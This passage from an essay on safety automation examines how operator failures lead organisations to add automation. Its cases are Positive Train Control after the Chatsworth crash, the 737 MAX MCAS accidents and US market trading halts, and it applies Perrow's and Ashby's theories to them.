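It is also easier to show that a device would have prevented a particular accident. The NTSB could say that an automatic system would have stopped the Metrolink train before the red signal, but it could not say as confidently that more training or a stricter supervisor would have made the engineer put down his phone. This comparison favours the device because its designers know the details of the accident they want it to prevent, while any accidents it may cause have not happened yet.

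Hollnagel and Dekker find these preferences early in the history of human factors, when Paul Fitts and his colleagues relied on training, design and automation. Training looked like an ideal and inexpensive solution, and most industries already used it. Automation was the "ultimate solution" because it replaced the unreliable person. On this account, an organisation may start with training and turn to automation when people keep making mistakes.

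Liability can add to the pressure to automate. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though carrying them was not yet general practice. An organisation that has declined to buy an available safety device may have to explain that decision in court. Accident reports have a less direct effect, because US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits for damages. The passengers' lawyers therefore could not simply present the NTSB's finding about the missing system. Automation can also create liability, for example when an automated device causes a crash.

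Labour costs favour automation when the alternative is another employee, because a second person in the cab must be paid for every trip, while most of the cost of a device comes at the start. This argument is weaker if the device needs maintenance and the operator needs extra practice to cope with its failures, as Bainbridge expected. A manager who compares the price of the device with years of wages may leave out the costs of maintenance and practice.

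It is also easier to check that a device is installed than that an operator is paying attention. An inspector can count how many locomotives have an automatic brake. Metrolink banned its engineers from using phones, but the NTSB found that managers could not adequately check whether engineers obeyed, because they work in closed cabs.

Still, an installed device may not serve its purpose. Rozzi (2015), in *The Organisational Precursors to Human Automation Interaction Issues in Safety-Critical Domains*, studied an alarm that warns air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low. In one case, the NTSB found that someone had covered the alarm's loudspeaker with masking tape to silence it. An inspection that only checked whether loudspeakers were installed would have missed this problem.

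### Three ways to automate a driver's work

Railways add automation in three main forms, which leave very different jobs for the driver.

A **vigilance device** warns the driver at intervals and brakes the train if the driver does not press a button or move a control in time. It can detect a driver who has fainted or fallen asleep, and it leaves normal driving to a person. But it tests only whether the driver responds, which is a poor measure of whether they are watching the track. Between Chatsworth station and the red signal, the engineer used the bell, horn, throttle and brakes, so a device that accepted those actions as proof of attention would not have braked the train.

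Train protection lets the driver operate the train as usual and overrides them by braking only if the train is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. In the scheme from Hollnagel's slides, the machine both detects and acts, but only after the driver has failed to. Drivers still stop at red signals themselves, so they keep much of the practice that Bainbridge worried operators would lose. They might still come to rely on the equipment to catch their mistakes.

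**Automatic operation** starts, drives and stops the train in place of the driver. Someone may stay on board to operate the doors and deal with faults, or the train may run without staff. If a driver stays in the cab to watch, they have the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge described. Railways often buy automatic operation to run trains closer together or to save on staff, and those purchases are not responses to operator failure. Railways can also reverse the change, as the Washington Metro did when it returned to manual driving after a collision in 2009.

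A railway that moves from vigilance devices to train protection and then to automatic operation has increased its level of automation twice. Whether that is escalation depends on what prompted each increase, and the Chatsworth case gives good evidence about only one of them.

### From Chatsworth to Positive Train Control

Positive Train Control (PTC) is the American form of train protection. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed, receives information about the signals and switches ahead, and calculates the distance needed to stop. If the driver does not slow down in time, the computer applies the brakes.

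The NTSB named the lack of such a system on Metrolink as a contributing cause of the collision. The engineer would also have stopped if a colleague had been watching him, but the NTSB did not list the lack of a colleague as a cause. By listing the lack of an automatic system, it included a remedy in its explanation of the accident.

Investigators had been discussing this response for 17 years when the Chatsworth accident happened. NTSB's *Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway Company (ATSF) Freight Trains ATSF 818* (1991), a report on a collision between two freight trains at Corona, California, already included "positive train separation" among its safety issues.

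President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October 2008, 34 days after the collision and 15 months before the NTSB adopted its report. The Act required PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger services or certain highly toxic cargoes. Congress was working on rail safety bills before Chatsworth, but the collision probably helps explain why the law passed when it did and why it set a firm deadline.

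The railways could not meet that deadline because they had to fit equipment to locomotives and along the track, and make it work when one company's trains ran on another's lines. In 2015, Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with a possible further extension to the end of 2020. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, announced on 29 December 2020, more than 12 years after the collision, that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles that required it. Banning phones or putting a second person in the cab would have taken much less time.

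PTC was also expensive relative to its safety benefits. In 2010, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that it would cost between about $9.5 billion and $13 billion over 20 years, roughly 20 times the value of the expected safety benefits. A regulator free to choose the cheapest way to save lives would have had trouble justifying PTC, but Congress had already required it, and the railways had to pay for much of it. The estimate counts against the idea that organisations choose automation because it saves money.

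Chatsworth fits the pattern because an operator failed to act, investigators tied the accident to a missing automatic system, and the railways then installed that system. The response may still have been right, since the engineer knew the rules, Metrolink's procedures had failed, and a machine could reliably carry out the missed action. The system's high cost is a better objection than the claim that investigators should have been more understanding towards the engineer.

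### How often organisations choose automation

A well-known case like Chatsworth is weak evidence of how organisations usually respond to failures. Some of the best counts of these responses come from hospitals, because they often follow a serious incident with a root-cause analysis, a formal review that ends in recommendations.

Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 root cause analyses at an American academic hospital. Training was the most common type of solution, at about 20% of those proposed, followed closely by process changes and then by reinforcing existing policies, at about 15%. Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, examined 227 analyses from the Australian state of Victoria. They rated only 8% of the recommendations as strong and 48% as weak. The most common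 types were changes to policies or documents, and training.

These results are evidence against the simple claim that organisations automate whenever an operator fails. They also suggest that the hierarchy of controls influences decisions less than its place in safety courses implies, since hospitals often choose remedies from near the bottom. However, hospitals may differ from railways because much of their work is hard to automate, and a review team can usually order a training session without asking for a large budget.

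According to Rozzi's history of the low-altitude alarm, after an airliner crashed while approaching Miami in 1972, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, for a system to warn controllers about aircraft flying too low. By 1977 the alarm was working at all 63 major US airports with the necessary radar equipment. The NTSB then found that controllers sometimes failed to respond even when the alarm was right.

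Rozzi counts 13 recommendations that the NTSB made about the problem between 1981 and 2006, none of which asked for a machine that would correct the aircraft's course itself. Such an escalation might have been expected, because people had failed under an arrangement that an earlier accident had created. Ten recommendations concerned the design of the alarm, such as giving it a different sound from the collision warning or sounding it only for the controller responsible. One of these ten appears to be counted twice because it asked for two changes. Two other recommendations concerned procedures, and one asked the FAA to reduce unnecessary alerts.

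One of NTSB's procedural recommendations, that controllers be required to pass every alert on to the pilot, came close to automation. The machine would have determined whether there was a danger, and the controller would have delivered the message. The FAA opposed the recommendation. It saw the alarm as a way to direct a controller's attention, whereas NTSB expected it to resolve the hazard. A procedure can thus raise the level of automation without any new equipment, so counting devices would miss some increases in automation.

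Rozzi's count covers one alarm in one country. It also records what an investigator requested, which may differ from what the regulator did. His study of two European air traffic organisations, which he calls Alphasky and Deltasky, shows why it is risky to infer an organisation's motives from the equipment it installs. Both installed the same kind of alarm, but only Alphasky's purchase fits the pattern. Alphasky made the alarm a priority after an aircraft flew into the ground, while Deltasky got it as part of a package when it replaced an ageing radar system.

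Alphasky also handled the alarm better. It worked out what the alarm was for, tested it with real traffic and involved controllers in adjusting it. Deltasky bought it without detailed requirements, and one controller said it went off for every approaching aircraft. Two organisations are too few for a general rule, but the comparison suggests that automating in response to an accident can be better than automating because a product is available. People who have just investigated a failure may understand better what the device needs to do.

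No cross-industry figure appears to exist for how often operators' failures lead to automation. Woods and Cook observed that data on how people react to failures were limited, and the hospital reviews and Rozzi's count fill only small parts of the gap. An adequate study would need a representative sample of operator failures, including minor ones, and would have to follow each from the investigation to the changes the organisation actually made.

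An organisation that rarely answers failures with automation could still become much more automated over time, because automation can outlast other remedies, such as training. Suppose a railway responds to nine failures with training and to a tenth with an automatic brake. Twenty years later, many of the trained drivers will have left, but the brake will probably still be there.

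## How added automation creates new failures

A layer of automation that an organisation adds after one failure can contribute to the next by four main routes:

- The layer acts on a false reading, as when a van's camera mistakes a shadow for a stopped lorry and the van brakes.
- The layer acts without the operator understanding why. The driver feels the van slow down and cannot tell whether it has detected a danger or developed a fault.
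- The layer interacts with another layer, as when a sign reader passes the wrong speed limit to the cruise control.
- The layer has a hidden cause of failure in common with another layer, such as a camera that both depend on.

Operators can misunderstand automation even when nothing is wrong with it. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, gives the example of Asiana 214, an airliner that hit a sea wall while landing at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster but selected an autopilot mode that began a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. That switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to a mode that no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. Neither the pilots at the controls nor the observer behind them noticed. The aircraft became too low and too slow, and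 the crew tried to climb away at 100 feet, which was too late.

Sheridan accepts that more training on the autothrottle's modes is one answer. But he also asks whether some systems are now too complex for a busy operator to understand when they need to, which may be very rarely.

### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), based on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly work out, so two or more failures can combine unexpectedly. Tight coupling means that one step follows another with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because he expected any system with both properties to have them sooner or later, however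 careful its staff were.

A university is complex but loosely coupled. A timetabling mistake may have strange effects, but people have days to sort them out. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

Adding a safety device can make a system both more complex and more tightly coupled. A system with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and an eleventh part adds ten more pairs. Most of these pairs will never interact, but the designer has to find the ones that do. The device also tends to tighten the coupling because it usually acts faster than a person.

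Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling place conflicting demands on an organisation. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need fast responses planned in advance. Automation supplies the planned responses and often leaves people less free to improvise.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling, so people may be tempted to call a system complex after it has had an accident. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" also point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have run complex and tightly coupled operations for years with few serious accidents. Perrow could reply that inevitable accidents can still be rare, but then his theory is little help in judging how much a particular safety device adds to the danger.

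### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a van has two safeguards against hitting a stopped lorry, and each fails with probability *p* when needed. If the safeguards share no cause of failure and fail independently, the probability that both fail is *p*².

Now suppose that a share *b* of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as low sun in the camera they depend on. The shared cause occurs with probability *bp*. Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − *b*)*p*, and the chance that both do so at once is the square of that. The probability of losing both safeguards is therefore about:

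(1 − *b*)²*p*² + *bp*

With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, roughly 11 times the 0.0001 for independent safeguards. Almost all of the total comes from the shared cause, though that cause accounts for only a tenth of each safeguard's failures.

A third safeguard of the same kind changes the first term to (1 − *b*)³*p*³, which is tiny, but leaves *bp* unchanged. The table gives the expected number of emergencies in a million in which all the safeguards fail.

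| Number of safeguards | If failures are independent | If a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 100 | 1,081 |
| Three | 1 | 1,001 |

The third safeguard cuts total failures by about 7%, whereas an engineer who assumed that the safeguards fail independently would expect 99%. Halving the shared portion to 5% would do far more, reducing failures with two safeguards from 1,081 to about 590. Adding a third safeguard that had nothing in common with the other two would reduce the 1,081 to about 11.

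The formula is simplified, because a real shared cause might disable only two safeguards out of three. *b* is also hard to estimate, since joint failures are rare and a company may have no record of any. The formula covers only safeguards that fail to act, not those that act wrongly. If each of three safeguards can brake the van on its own, and each does so wrongly on one trip in a thousand, the van will brake wrongly on about three trips in a thousand. Engineers can require two safeguards to agree before the van brakes, but then it will miss more real dangers.

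### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed soon after take-off within five months, killing everyone on board. Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019 with 157. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which drew on the preliminary accident reports, examined how Boeing had assessed the safety of a system involved in both crashes.

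The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and their redesigned housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first intended MCAS for higher speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

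Boeing did not add MCAS in response to a pilot's failure to intervene, so its introduction does not fit the five-step pattern. The accidents still show how an added layer of automation can fail, and the response to them is relevant to the pattern.

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough for MCAS to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Repeating the push made sense if the angle really was too high, but a faulty sensor could keep giving the same reading for the rest of the flight.

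Indonesia's final accident report, published in October 2019, traced the Lion Air fault to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. An automatic system allowed a mistake made far from the cockpit to affect the flight, as with the designers' errors that worried Bainbridge.

#### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It rated this hazard in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed, and it depended on how Boeing expected pilots to react.

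Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise unwanted movement of the stabiliser, would be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would act at once to relieve the force on the control column. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft.

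Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator. It made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop, but did not get the other warnings that a faulty sensor would have caused. When Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall at low speed, it had pilots assess the hazard again in a simulator and kept the same rating.

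#### What the crews faced

On both accident flights, the captain's control column began shaking at about the time of take-off to warn of a stall, and the captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, the nose began to drop. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same problem and landed safely.

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | Crew's response to the nose-down movements | Result |
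|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20° | Switched off the electric trim after several movements, briefly switched it back on, then trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes with the wheel switches, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | About 59° | Apparently switched off the electric trim after two movements, then switched it back on shortly before impact | Crashed |

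The NTSB found that the three crews all reacted differently, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed. When the NTSB issued its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said they addressed the gap between the assumed and actual reactions and did not analyse the pilots' conduct.

The Lion Air 610 crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which should have stopped MCAS from activating. When they retracted the flaps, the nose-down movements resumed. A crew who knew how MCAS worked might have seen the connection, but Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

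The Ethiopian crew came closer to responding as Boeing expected. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down when they switched off the electric trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief nose-up commands from the pilots' switches, which would have worked only with the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

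Boeing's assessment effectively treated the pilots as a safeguard against MCAS. The sensor fault that activated MCAS also weakened that safeguard, because it produced a stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that divided the crew's attention. The formula for common-cause failures therefore applies to people too. Multiplying the chance of a false activation by the chance that an undistracted pilot mishandles it treats two related failures as independent.

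Perrow's theory only partly fits these accidents. The system was tightly coupled, since MCAS could act again every five seconds, and its effects were hard to understand. But Perrow was mainly concerned with combinations of failures, and here one bad sensor caused most of the trouble. An ordinary engineering check for single points of failure should have found this weakness, so the accidents were hardly an unavoidable result of complexity.

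#### The repair

The first remedy after the Lion Air crash was a procedure for pilots, which the FAA issued nine days later in an emergency directive. The directive told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. It also added details about the effects of a faulty sensor to the flight manual. After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA prohibited flights of the aircraft (FAA, 2021).

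Boeing then changed the software. The version the FAA approved in November 2020 compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS from activating if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. The FAA also required changes to other alerts and procedures, and new pilot training, including simulator sessions.

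Boeing's repair relied partly on more automation. Comparing the left and right instruments had been the pilots' job, but after crews failed to respond as the designers expected, Boeing had software make the comparison for MCAS. The left and right readings differed by 20 degrees on one accident flight and 59 on the other, so this check would have kept MCAS from activating on both. Boeing also made MCAS less powerful, which returned some control to the pilots.

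The comparison cannot detect an error when both sensors are wrong by the same amount, as the airspeed displays were in Casner and colleagues' 747 simulator. When the sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, so it can only keep MCAS inactive and leave the pilots to fly without it.

The NTSB made seven recommendations, most of them about the assessment process. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reconsider any assessment that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, and to account for all the alerts pilots might face at once. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing such assumptions. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating how likely operators were to make errors with a particular design.

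### Automatic halts in US share trading

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the prices of many US shares collapsed within minutes and then recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, worked with the exchanges on ways to prevent a repeat. No single operator had the job of stopping the fall, so the case does not strictly begin with an operator's failure, but it provides an unusually complete record of automatic safeguards whose faults led to more automatic rules.

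The SEC approved trial circuit breakers for single shares in June 2010, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The breakers stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in five minutes, according to a presentation by Moise (2023). They halted large companies' shares too often, erroneous trades could also trigger them, and the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly.

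In April 2013, the exchanges began to replace the breakers with a system called limit up-limit down. A computer calculates a reference price, usually the average over the previous five minutes, and sets a band around it. Nobody may trade outside the band. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains that trading stops for at least five minutes if the best available price stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds. For larger and more actively traded securities, the band at the time was 5% either way, and twice as wide in the first 15 minutes and the last 25 minutes of the day.

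Under the old breakers, a single erroneous trade could halt trading in a share. The new system improved on them in this one respect, because its bands were designed to prevent such trades.

#### 24 August 2015

US shares opened sharply lower on Monday, 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in markets abroad. The bands set off 1,278 trading halts that day, according to SEC staff figures reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products and the remaining 220 were in other securities. Most exchange-traded products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of assets and whose own shares trade on an exchange. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts, while the affected ones had more than three each on average.

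Trading halted five times in the first half hour, from 9:30 to 10:00, for one fund designed to hold the less volatile shares in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Three of its reopenings lasted just 15 seconds, the time the rules took to trigger another halt. Investors could trade the fund for less than two minutes of that half hour.

Professional traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its assets by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That was hard on 24 August because many of the assets had no current price. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by its staff, reports that by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. The exchange's opening process included manual steps, especially on volatile days. But the late openings can't explain all the volatility,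 because a large fund that tracked Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, even though all of those shares had opened on time.

The halts then made it harder for prices to recover. NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many ETFs, restarted trading with an auction and used "collars" to limit how far the auction price could be from the last price. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes SEC staff on how these collars could leave buy or sell orders unfilled. If a fund's proper price was outside the collar, the fund reopened at the wrong price, soon reached the edge of its new price band and was halted again.

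The wider bands in the first 15 minutes added to the problem. Browne (2015), in a letter to the SEC about ETF trading that day, reported that these bands let prices fall in larger steps than they could later rise. In a simplified example, a fund could fall from $100 to $90 in one step before 9:45, but the narrower band after 9:45 would let it rise only to $94.50 in the next. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, reports that about 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. Many halts therefore held back a recovery, though some may have prevented the price from overshooting.

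#### A stale index and a shared shock

A separate circuit breaker stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. It did not trigger on 24 August because the official index was down by at most 5.2%, although the largest fund that tracks it had fallen by 7.8%. The index used prices from the exchange where each share is listed, so any share that had not yet opened in New York counted at Friday's closing price. SEC staff concluded that these old prices probably made the index's fall look smaller. A false reading can therefore stop a safeguard from acting, as well as trigger it needlessly. It is unclear whether a market-wide halt would have helped, since that fund had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

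The halts were also far from independent. Gerig and Murphy found that the quarter of ETFs that most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to halt than the quarter that followed it least. ETFs with the largest surges in trading were seven times more likely to halt than those with the smallest, and those with the greatest loss of available orders were five times more likely. The exchanges had given each security its own safeguard, but one shock to the whole market triggered hundreds of them within minutes. A rule that works well when one fund is halted may work badly when 300 others are halted too, because traders need their prices to value it.

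These figures do not show how much harm the halts did. Gerig and Murphy treat a halt as a sign that a price has already moved sharply, and some investors might have sold at even worse prices without the halts. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, argued that the rules for stopping trading had worked. It blamed the uncoordinated rules for restarting trading, noting that exchanges used different methods to set the reopening price. Perrow's theory fits this case better than it fits the 737 MAX, because most of the individual rules worked as intended and their combination caused the damage.

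#### The later rules

The exchanges and the SEC responded with a series of amendments:

- In 2016, they changed how the system sets a reference price when a security opens without a trade. The old method often produced misleading prices, which triggered unnecessary halts.
- In January 2017, the SEC approved a rule that a halt must last until the exchange that lists the security has reopened it. Previously, other exchanges could resume after ten minutes. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) makes an exception for technical breakdowns at the listing exchange.
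- In April 2017, it approved a requirement to publish the reference price and collars for each reopening auction, as SEC (2017) sets out. The listing exchanges also agreed to extend an auction automatically and widen its collars if buyers and sellers could not be matched.
- In 2019, it made the system permanent and removed the wider bands at the start of the day.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) explains that the last change was made because the narrowing of the bands at 9:45 had been causing halts unrelated to volatility. But when the exchanges applied narrower opening bands to past data, they found that halts and near-halts in the opening period could quadruple for ordinary shares and triple for exchange-traded products. They expected traders to prevent this by adjusting their orders. The SEC accepted the risk and asked for a later review.

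The same order contains evidence in favour of the system. More than 90% of the times a price reached the edge of its band, the episode ended within five seconds without a halt. SEC economists found that the bands had reduced brief extreme price swings compared with the earlier breakers, though this finding depended on the method they used. Another analysis found more halts and more cancelled trades in smaller securities, but it covered the period before the 2016 correction.

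These amendments resemble escalation because experience with one set of automatic rules led to another. But most adjusted existing rules, and only some took decisions away from people. The SEC also required quarterly and annual reports on how the bands performed, so the exchanges have to look for problems before the next crisis. Boeing's assessment of MCAS relied on assumptions about pilots that the first accident proved wrong.

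### Norman's reply

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argues that poor feedback is at fault in the accidents that critics blame on too much automation. He thinks automation has become intelligent enough to take over people's work, but not intelligent enough to handle every abnormality or keep people properly informed. He argues that designers should make it either more intelligent or less.

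One of his examples is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

Norman compares a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to a copilot. Both have delegated the flying, but only the copilot comments on anything unusual, and would probably have mentioned having to correct the aircraft more and more. Norman also describes a commuter flight in 1979 on which the captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer did not realise, because the captain rarely answered him even when well. Automation played no part in the crash that followed, and Norman took this as evidence that the real problem was missing feedback.

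Norman's argument explains part of what happened on the 737 MAX. The crews had many warnings, but none indicated that the aircraft was pushing its nose down because one sensor gave a high reading. A copilot pushing the nose down might have explained why, and the captain could then have checked the other side's instruments. He also warned against giving people more alarms, each triggered by a single threshold, and the MAX crews had several at once.

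Even with better feedback, MCAS could still have pushed the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor. The crew would also have had to understand that feedback and respond to it while struggling with the controls. The repair made MCAS more intelligent, by having it compare the sensors, and less powerful. This is consistent with Norman's advice, but both changes reduced the need for feedback.

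In the 2015 case, traders lacked information about when and at what price a fund would reopen, and the 2017 requirement to publish auction details was the kind of remedy Norman favoured. But the rules themselves also had to change, because even a trader who knew a fund's proper price could not have bought it during a halt or moved its auction price past the collar.

After almost any accident, someone can claim that more intelligent automation would have prevented it. It is hard to imagine evidence that would count against this claim, so an organisation could use it to justify more automation every time. Norman did allow for removing automation instead. He attributed poor feedback to the fact that a designer's job seems finished once the device works, and the device can work without giving feedback.

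Norman acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build automation that keeps people informed without irritating them. During an informal simulator test of a fuel leak, he saw a flight engineer miss the sideways tilt of the control wheel even though he had read the report of a real leak in which it was a clue. Thirty years later, two of the NTSB's seven recommendations after the MAX crashes asked the FAA to develop standards for systems that show pilots which of several alerts to deal with first, and then to require airlines to have such systems. A system like this could supply the feedback Norman wanted, but it would also add another layer of automation, which could direct a crew to the wrong problem if it relied on the same faulty sensor.

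## Why unforeseen events defeat prepared intervention procedures

Even a reasonable procedure works only under certain conditions. The procedure that the FAA issued after the Lion Air crash did not save the Ethiopian Airlines crew, who apparently carried out its main step when the aircraft was already badly out of trim.

Suppose the delivery company writes a procedure for brake failure. When the warning light comes on, the driver changes down through the gears, steers on to the hard shoulder and phones the depot. The procedure depends on four conditions:

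- The driver recognises the event. A driver who blames a patch of ice will follow the procedure for ice.
- The instruments work, so the light comes on when the brakes fail and stays off when they don't.
- The tools and people are available, including a hard shoulder, a phone signal and somebody at the depot.
- There is time to finish the steps before the van reaches the traffic ahead.

Recognising that a procedure applies is harder than training makes it seem. The crew of Air France 447 had a procedure for unreliable airspeed but did not realise that it applied. Clewley and Nixon (2021), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, tested 65 airline pilots on cockpit events that ranged from typical to untypical. Typicality made more difference when the symptoms changed or came and went, as they often do in real faults.

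One event can break several of these conditions together. A driver with a blank dashboard could normally phone the depot for advice, but not if the electrical fault that blanked the dashboard also cut off the phone. A storm can bring down phone masts while 40 drivers call the same dispatcher. Similarly, a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 disabled traffic lights and caused many driverless cars to request remote help at once. This is the common-cause problem again, because the fallback for one condition often depends on another.

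### Too many combinations to write down

An organisation can respond to unforeseen events by writing more procedures, but faults can occur in combination. If engineers at a plant list 200 possible faults and write a procedure for each, there are still 19,900 possible pairs of faults and 1,313,400 possible triples. A writer who finished one procedure every working day would need about 80 years for the pairs and more than 5,000 years for the triples.

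Not every combination of faults needs its own procedure. Many are harmless, and operators can handle others by following two procedures side by side. A pair is dangerous when the two procedures conflict or one fault hides the other, but someone has to examine the combinations to find these pairs.

Engineers can also leave out combinations that are very unlikely. This is sensible for any one combination but risky for all of them together. Suppose each of the 200 faults is present 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. A particular pair is then present about a millionth of the time, but there are 19,900 possible pairs, so the plant has exactly two faults about 1.6% of the time.

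Procedures for single faults would still cover about nine in ten of the occasions when anything is wrong, so they are well worth having. But that estimate assumes faults occur independently, which is the most favourable case. A fire or flood can cause a dozen faults at once, and is likely to be among the more dangerous emergencies.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) put a related limit into mathematical form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, using a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator's goal is to make it a good one.

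Ashby's simple result assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance. With 1,000 disturbances and 50 responses, any one outcome can be reached for at most 50 disturbances, so covering all 1,000 takes at least 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 distinct outcomes. If only one outcome is safe, the 50 responses can deal with at most 50 of the 1,000 disturbances.

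Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

The regulator can reduce the smallest possible variety of outcomes only by having more responses.

General responses partly escape this limit because they break the condition by giving the same outcome for several disturbances. A driver who pulls over and stops gets much the same result whether the trouble is a flat tyre, a failing engine or a loose load. Ashby extended the result to cases in which each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes from 1,000 ÷ 50 to 1,000 ÷ (50 × *k*). If each response gives the same outcome for 20 different disturbances, 50 responses could be enough to bring all 1,000 disturbances to one safe outcome.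 Whether they are enough depends on the table, because the formula gives only a minimum.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that a regulator can need fewer responses than there are disturbances, because buffering absorbs disturbances without a specific response. A popular version of the law ignores buffering and so always requires at least as many responses as disturbances. A bacterium survives in a complicated environment with two actions, moving randomly more often or less often. Ashby's example of a passive block is a tortoise's shell, which protects against both bites and blows.

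*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) objects that the law of requisite variety is a limited tautology and that treating it as an empirical truth can make designers miss options. Ashby partly conceded this when he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and concerns only the possible arrangements of a table. We cannot use it to show that a particular plant has too few procedures, because nobody has the plant's full table. The law is more useful for checking claims that a fixed list of specific responses will cover an open-ended list of events. Anyone who makes such a claim has to explain which responses are general and why they would still work.

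The regulator in Ashby's game can see the disturbance, whereas operators depend on instruments. If the instruments can distinguish only five conditions, an operator with 50 responses can use only five of them. Under the simple condition, the minimum number of outcomes then rises from 20 to 200, so losing information can be as bad as losing equipment.

The number of possible combinations also helps operators. Someone who knows ten basic actions can combine any three of them in order to produce 720 different responses, though most will make no sense in a given emergency. A person who understands the plant can pick out the sensible ones on the spot, without anyone having listed them in advance.

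### What the operator has to add

Bainbridge thought operators needed more than procedures to deal with unfamiliar events. Procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the organisation relies on operators to notice and fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

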